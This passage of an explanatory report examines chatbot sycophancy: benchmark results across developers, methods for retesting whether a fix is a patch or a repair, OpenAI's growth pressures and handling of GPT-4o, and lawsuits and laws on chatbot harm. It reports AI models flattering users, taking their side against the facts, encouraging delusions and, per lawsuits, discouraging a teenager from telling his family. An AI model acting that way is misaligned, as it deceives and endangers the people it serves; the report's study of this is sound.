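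*The broadest survey found no improvement across the industry.* Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, a user facing a choice, such as how much money to give away, mentioned which way they were leaning. The researchers counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each answer, and found that every model gave more arguments for it than against it.

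Among models released since 2024, the share of supporting arguments fell by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. The p-value of 0.766 implies a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points, so the survey can rule out an industry-wide fall of more than about two points a year. A straight trend line could still hide a rise before April 2025 and a fall afterwards. The messages are also about how to divide a sum of money, a topic that rarely involves the kind of delusions seen in the conversations that made GPT-4o notorious.

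Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,500 people in which participants stated a leaning, then talked to a chatbot before deciding. Although the chatbot favoured whatever they already thought, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together than those who had no chat, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Moderate sycophancy may therefore do little damage to ordinary decisions, but the experiment doesn't show how it affects someone in a mental health crisis.

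The most recent comparison is by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*. In each of 390 scenarios, a simulated user sent five messages pressing the model for agreement or praise that the facts did not justify. For example, the user might ask for a complaint accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, with no evidence of intent. The model failed if it gave in, even partly.

Grok 4.6 failed least often, in 26.2% of scenarios, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra close behind at 27.4%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed in 42.3% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. The researchers deliberately kept difficult scenarios, so failure rates in everyday use should be lower, and the ranking is more informative than the rates themselves. OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra has no separate sycophancy score, and the ranking partly fills that gap. It suggests that OpenAI, which had the worst scandal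 over flattery, is now among the better developers. But Google's model was one of the worst in the test, about 17 months after every developer had a chance to learn from OpenAI's scandal.

### How flattery changed form

Older tests of sycophancy, which mostly check whether a model accepts a false claim, have become too easy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran such tests on recent models and found sycophancy in almost none of 720 answers. In a newer test with only ten prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's slanted account of events in half the cases.

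The newer test comes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), published the month after the scandal. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When other Reddit users had judged the poster at fault, the eight models tested still took the poster's side 42% of the time on average, and the worst did so 65% of the time. A model can do this politely and without stating anything false, so the older tests would miss it.

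*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found a similar split between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 0.3% of its answers about chemistry, 1.3% of those about economics, and 41.9% of those about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4's rate for moral reasoning was 53.9%. The models mostly praised the user's answer and seldom the user. Praise such as "That's a nuanced answer" is less ridiculous than calling someone a genius, and fewer people would post a screenshot of it.

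This looks like the subtler flattery that Georgetown Law warned about, but the evidence for a change over time is indirect. *Sycophantic Praise* tested no models from before April 2025, and older models may have praised moral reasoning just as much while also flattering people in cruder ways. Models may also do well on chemistry simply because wrong answers there are easy to recognise and therefore easy to train against.

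Most of these studies also tested models through an API, the interface programmers use, whereas the public uses an app with its own system prompt and other additions. Klem and Peters compared the two in 2026, using the Reddit quarrels and 57,000 responses. They counted four behaviours as sycophantic: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's account of events, and telling both sides of a quarrel that they were in the right.

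| Chatbot | Sycophantic responses in the app | Sycophantic responses through the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |

ChatGPT had the highest rate in the app, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's good result in *FIGS*. Klem and Peters tested an older model, ChatGPT-5.3, and count some ordinary kindness as sycophancy. Telling someone that their jealousy is understandable would count against the model, even if it then said that they had behaved badly. Pulipaka and colleagues score such acknowledgement separately. Kindness can't explain the whole result, though, because ChatGPT told both sides of a quarrel that they were in the right more often in the app than through the API, by 24 percentage points, and at least one answer in each pair must have been wrong by the forum's standards.

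Overall, OpenAI's models became much less likely to encourage delusions and somewhat less likely to flatter. The remaining problems are milder and concentrated in questions about morals and relationships, which have no set of correct answers to check against. The other developers show no common trend. These results support the middle view more than the other two, although OpenAI's progress on delusions went well beyond removing the replies that people had mocked.

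### Four re-tests that separate a patch from a repair

An outsider who can't see how a developer changed its product can still learn a good deal by retesting it in four ways. The examples in the table come from earlier cases.

| Re-test | Likely result after a symptom patch | Likely result after a repair of the cause | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same prompt | Pass | Pass | Google's search stopped summarising two queries about liver tests |
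| Reworded prompts | Some failures | Pass | Slightly different wording brought a summary back |
| A related fault | Failure | Fewer failures | Google's image-labelling service applied "Mammals" only to darker-skinned characters |
| The next model | The fault may return | Pass | GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins after OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality |

Reporters usually repeat the same prompt. This is the least informative of the four tests, because a product patched only for that prompt passes as easily as one whose underlying problem was fixed. It is mainly useful for identifying developers that have done nothing, and even that takes more than one attempt. Klem and Peters sent each prompt to the apps three times, and on the three behaviours that an automated grader judged, all three answers got the same verdict only 76% of the time.

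Rewording the prompt is much more informative. Suppose a patched product handles each new wording correctly half the time and a repaired one does so 95% of the time. The patched product then has a 3% chance of passing five different wordings (0.5^5), while the repaired one has a 77% chance (0.95^5). If a patch and a repair seemed equally likely before the test, a product that passes all five is about 25 times as likely to have been repaired as patched. The wordings need to differ substantially, because a filter that misses one synonym will probably miss similar ones.

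Testers can check for flattery by adding social pressure to a question. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) did this with questions about dementia care, using five levels of pressure. It scored the answers on seven criteria, including whether they mentioned the risks of deceiving patients and suggested honest alternatives. GPT-5 met all seven criteria at the lowest level of pressure and an average of four at the highest, while Mistral Large fell from 6.0 to 0.2. The two models would have seemed nearly equal if tested only with the neutral wording.

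Testing for related faults takes more judgement because someone must decide what counts as related. A tester checking a fix for flattery might start with bad business plans, then try quarrels, delusions and moral arguments. A single test of each kind can mislead. *AI induced psychosis* notes that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well on the author's test of delusions, perhaps because the simulated users had different personalities.

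The tester should also check for the opposite fault, because a correction for flattery can go too far, as Google's correction for bias in images did. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophantic failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios that tested for coldness, the rate at which it failed to acknowledge what people were going through rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A longer instruction that also asked for warmth reduced sycophancy to 24.9% with hardly any coldness. Instructions aimed at a particular fault can evidently have a large effect, unlike the general rewording that earlier researchers tried.

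The next model is the best test of whether a repair lasted, because a developer may drop an old instruction or train on new data that contains the same problem. It is also the slowest test, and outsiders may not know when a new model has arrived. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with results from the same test in August. The model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but the ratio had reversed by October, even though the model's name had not changed. Testers should therefore record the date as well as the model name, and save the full answers in case the old version disappears.

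A product may pass all four even if its company has not changed its launch review, because the staff could have fixed this one fault very thoroughly.

### Speed and depth in software security

Software companies have dealt with public exposure for much longer than chatbot developers. Security researchers often argue about whether to publish a flaw before the company has a fix. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publication made companies release fixes faster, raising the chance of a release at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

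Fast fixes are not always thorough. *Déjà vu-lnerability* (Stone, 2021), written for Google's Project Zero security team, reviewed 24 previously unknown flaws that attackers had used in 2020. Six were closely related to flaws that researchers had already disclosed. In some cases, attackers had revived an old attack by changing only a line or two. Stone concluded that more careful investigation and repair might have prevented a quarter of the attacks.

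The comparison with security flaws is imperfect, because attackers search for weak repairs to security flaws, while most people who encounter a flattering chatbot are not looking for flaws. Flattery is also harder to repair. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines of code and search for similar ones elsewhere, but nobody can identify lines that make a language model flatter people. Shallow repairs are therefore probably at least as common in chatbots as in ordinary software.

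## Commercial pressure, lawsuits and legal duties

A company may also reverse a good fix because some customers liked the fault, such as a chatbot's flattery. Users' ratings had helped make ChatGPT flattering, and OpenAI still needed those users to come back after it withdrew the flattering update of April 2025.

### Growth targets at OpenAI

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who runs the product, recalled that this was controversial at a company that had judged its work by whether its researchers' demonstrations were impressive. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo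 whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

Turley had reason to worry. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November, the second monthly decline that year. ChatGPT was still well ahead, with more than 800 million weekly users. Gizmodo reported that a leaked memo in December raised the alert level to "code red".

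Protecting the most vulnerable users need not slow a company's growth much. If the 0.15% of users who show possible signs of emotional reliance all left, the loss would be about 3% of the gain OpenAI wanted (0.15 / 5), or somewhat more if they use ChatGPT more often than others. Growth and safety still conflict because the warmth that may harm a few people appeals to many more. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says that people return because ChatGPT is useful, but a count of daily users also includes people who can't stop using it.

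### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

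OpenAI also made GPT-5's default personality warmer, according to its release notes for 15 August, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question" because users had found the original too reserved. The warmer version later did poorly on OpenAI's mental health tests, but the company published no score for the original, so the added warmth may not have been the reason.

People who disliked GPT-4o's flattery posted screenshots of it in April. When the model was removed in August, people who missed it protested at least as effectively to get it back, even though Altman himself had called it too sycophantic. Public reaction can therefore push a company back towards behaviour that the public has criticised. The protesters had some reason to object, since losing a familiar tool overnight is a real inconvenience and losing a companion may be worse. But the people most upset by GPT-4o's removal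 probably included some of those it was harming.

By mid-October, Altman was saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company planned to let users choose a friendlier personality and to allow erotic conversations for adults. It said the protests had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Offering these controls is better than making the model more flattering for everyone, but the people who most want constant agreement are also the most likely to turn them up. In later tests, GPT-5.4 encouraged delusions much less than GPT-4o had, which suggests that OpenAI avoided the worst outcome.

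OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, which may have been about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to all 800 million weekly users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who were making their own replacements. OpenAI helped make this possible by keeping the model available to programmers through its API, as it confirmed in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

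OpenAI retired GPT-4o nine months after conceding that an update to it had raised safety concerns. The company gave low use and better alternatives as its reasons, and did not mention flattery or harm.

### What the lawsuits allege about testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI that August. He died before the flattering update came out, so the case concerns the GPT-4o that OpenAI was already offering.

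Florida has made the most detailed public allegation about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. It sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general called the suit the first of its kind by a state (Fortune, 2026). Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI evaluated the model for one week, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted longer. According to Florida, the team responsible for catastrophic risks later admitted that the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

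The allegation concerns GPT-4o's first release in May 2024. If true, OpenAI's managers had already launched a model over their own staff's objections a year before they did so with the April 2025 update. A week of testing can be long enough to run a fixed set of questions about dangerous chemicals, but it is too short to learn what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot every day for months. More staff or computers would not have solved that problem.

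Florida's evidence on flattery varies in strength. PPC Land reports that the complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This proves little, because the correct answer to many questions is yes. Florida also quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive, which is much harder for the company to dispute.

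OpenAI's frankness about that failure has therefore hurt its legal position. Its lawyers may prefer a less detailed explanation next time, and outsiders would then learn less about what went wrong in the launch review. Lawsuits can also bring more information out, since a court can order a company to hand over documents it would never have put in a blog post. Court-ordered disclosure may well have the larger effect, but it takes years, while legal caution could shape the company's next public statement.

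On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively claimed its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and of using flattery to keep people engaged. Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

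### OpenAI's defence and the progress of the cases

California's courts have grouped many of the private suits into one proceeding in San Francisco. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them, and the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes the grouped suits as arising from GPT-4o. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen in July 2026 and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

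OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. A company can be strictly liable for a defective product, even if it took reasonable care. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take such care. Evidence of shortened testing would then matter more, so a win for OpenAI on this point could draw more attention to its launch review. No court appears to have settled the question.

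In a separate case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to issue a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence fits a case about harm to strangers better than one in which the user told the chatbot he wanted to die.

In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. The judge allowed it to proceed alongside the related state cases.

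One of the newest suits concerns a later model than GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and romanticised death. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father says the chatbot persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The most serious exchanges were in March and April, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and introduced its tests for long conversations about suicide. If a court accepts the father's account, it will be evidence that those tests still miss some dangerous conversations, perhaps because talk of Stoic philosophers does not look like a crisis at first.

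Lawsuits can make a bad release cost the developer money, but they are a slow way to improve testing. Swift reports that the San Francisco litigation could last for years. Any verdict about GPT-4o will concern a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose, though a settlement could include rules for future launches.

### What the attorneys general asked for

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from American states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and asked for commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter (Attorneys General, 2025) contains 16 requests. The table compares those most relevant to the launch process with what companies were already doing.

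| Request | Closest existing practice |
| --- | --- |
| Test for harmful flattery and delusional outputs before release | OpenAI's tests for sycophancy and mental health, both added after April 2025 |
| Recall a product if the company cannot stem dangerous outputs, using a documented procedure with a record of success | OpenAI's rollback, for which it had published no procedure |
| Publish safety results before a rollout | Safety reports, which usually appear at launch but sometimes weeks later |
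| Separate decisions about safety from efforts to raise revenue | No published rule at OpenAI |
| Name the executives responsible and judge them on safety as well as growth | OpenAI has not named who approves a model's behaviour |
| Let outsiders test models before release and publish without the company's approval | Outside tests, mainly for severe risks |
| Log incidents publicly and set response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs | Occasional public explanations |
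| Tell users who may have seen harmful outputs | General announcements to everyone |

Meeting the request for recalls would take more than replacing a chatbot quickly. A developer can do that for every user within about a day, which carmakers and other manufacturers of physical products cannot, but it needs a safe version to restore. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version that flattered people and returned to one that also did. A proper procedure would require the company to test the older version before restoring it, and would include a rule about customers who want the recalled product back, as they did that August.

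Another weakness is the definition of "delusional" output, which includes anything false or likely to mislead the user. That would cover almost every factual mistake a chatbot makes, so a company could not realistically log them all. The regulators defined flattery more narrowly, borrowing largely from OpenAI's 2 May post explaining its own failure.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such letters have no legal force but can prepare the ground for lawsuits. This one apparently did, since its signatories included Florida and five of the eight states that sued in October 2026.

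The states also have stronger tools, including subpoenas, which are legal demands for records. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served one on OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena covers how OpenAI keeps users engaged and deals with sycophancy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively". The records could show whether anyone weighed the 5% growth target against the safety of a warmer model.

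### What the law requires

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Operators must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child to take breaks. The law directly addresses the worst failures in the lawsuits, but it does not require developers to test for flattery before release.

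California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also set rules for the most capable models. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the California law and the EU code. To comply with them, OpenAI commits to assess each covered model before release and to withhold it if the remaining risk is too high.

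The rule covers only very large harms. The framework defines the relevant risks as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It currently addresses four kinds:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over a model

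A picture of a Viking with the wrong ancestry and a search summary that recommends eating rocks are plainly outside this definition. Flattery is less clear, because the answer depends on what counts as one incident. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found three deaths among their cases, each after separate conversations. If each conversation is an incident, such cases would never reach the threshold of 50 deaths, however many there were. If a faulty update is a single incident, a product with 500 million users would reach the threshold if one in 10 million users died.

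But the harm would probably also have to fit one of the four categories. Harmful manipulation seems the closest, but the framework describes it as influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, which have little in common with a chatbot praising one person's delusions. OpenAI calls its approach to this category "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. So even under the closest legal category, a flattering model would not have to pass a test.

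California and the EU have different rules for reporting incidents after release. OpenAI must report what California calls "critical safety incidents", which are tied largely to catastrophic risks and loss of control. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", a broader category that includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health. A suicide could therefore qualify under the EU law if the model contributed to it, although that would be hard to establish. Embarrassing or offensive answers would normally not qualify under either law.

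OpenAI's internal plan for incidents is broader than its reporting duties. Staff may learn of a possible incident from users' feedback, support tickets or the press, and must then assess how serious it is. After an investigation, the company takes steps to address the root causes and holds a retrospective "if needed". With a plan like this, Microsoft might have noticed the complaint it overlooked on its support forum in 2022. But OpenAI decides which incidents deserve a retrospective, and it does not have to publish the result. OpenAI (2026), the announcement of the framework, says that some of the company's practices go beyond current legal requirements, so the company could presumably drop those without breaking the law.

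The table compares the main voluntary changes since 2024 with these three sets of rules.

| Voluntary change | Legal counterpart | What still rests on the company's word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests for severe risks before release | California's frontier-AI law and the EU code | Where the company sets its thresholds |
| Safety reports on new models | California's frontier-AI law and the EU code | Scores for flattery and other ordinary faults |
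| Safeguards for users who mention suicide | California's companion-chatbot law | How well the safeguards work in long conversations |
| Investigation of incidents | Reports to authorities about the gravest ones | Public explanations of all the others |
| OpenAI's rule that flattery or a bad personality can block a launch | None | The whole rule |
| OpenAI's opt-in alpha tests and notices of small updates | None | Both promises |
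| Google's tests for historical errors in images | None | Whether Google repeats them for each new model |
| xAI's publication of Grok's prompts | None | The whole promise, which xAI seems to have stopped keeping |

General consumer law partly fills the gap. If a company tells the public it tests for flattery and then doesn't, a state can sue it for deception, much as the eight states did over OpenAI's broader claims of safety. But this protection depends on the company having made a specific promise. States have a much weaker basis for suing a developer that says nothing about its launch review, so the threat of such suits may also encourage companies to promise less.
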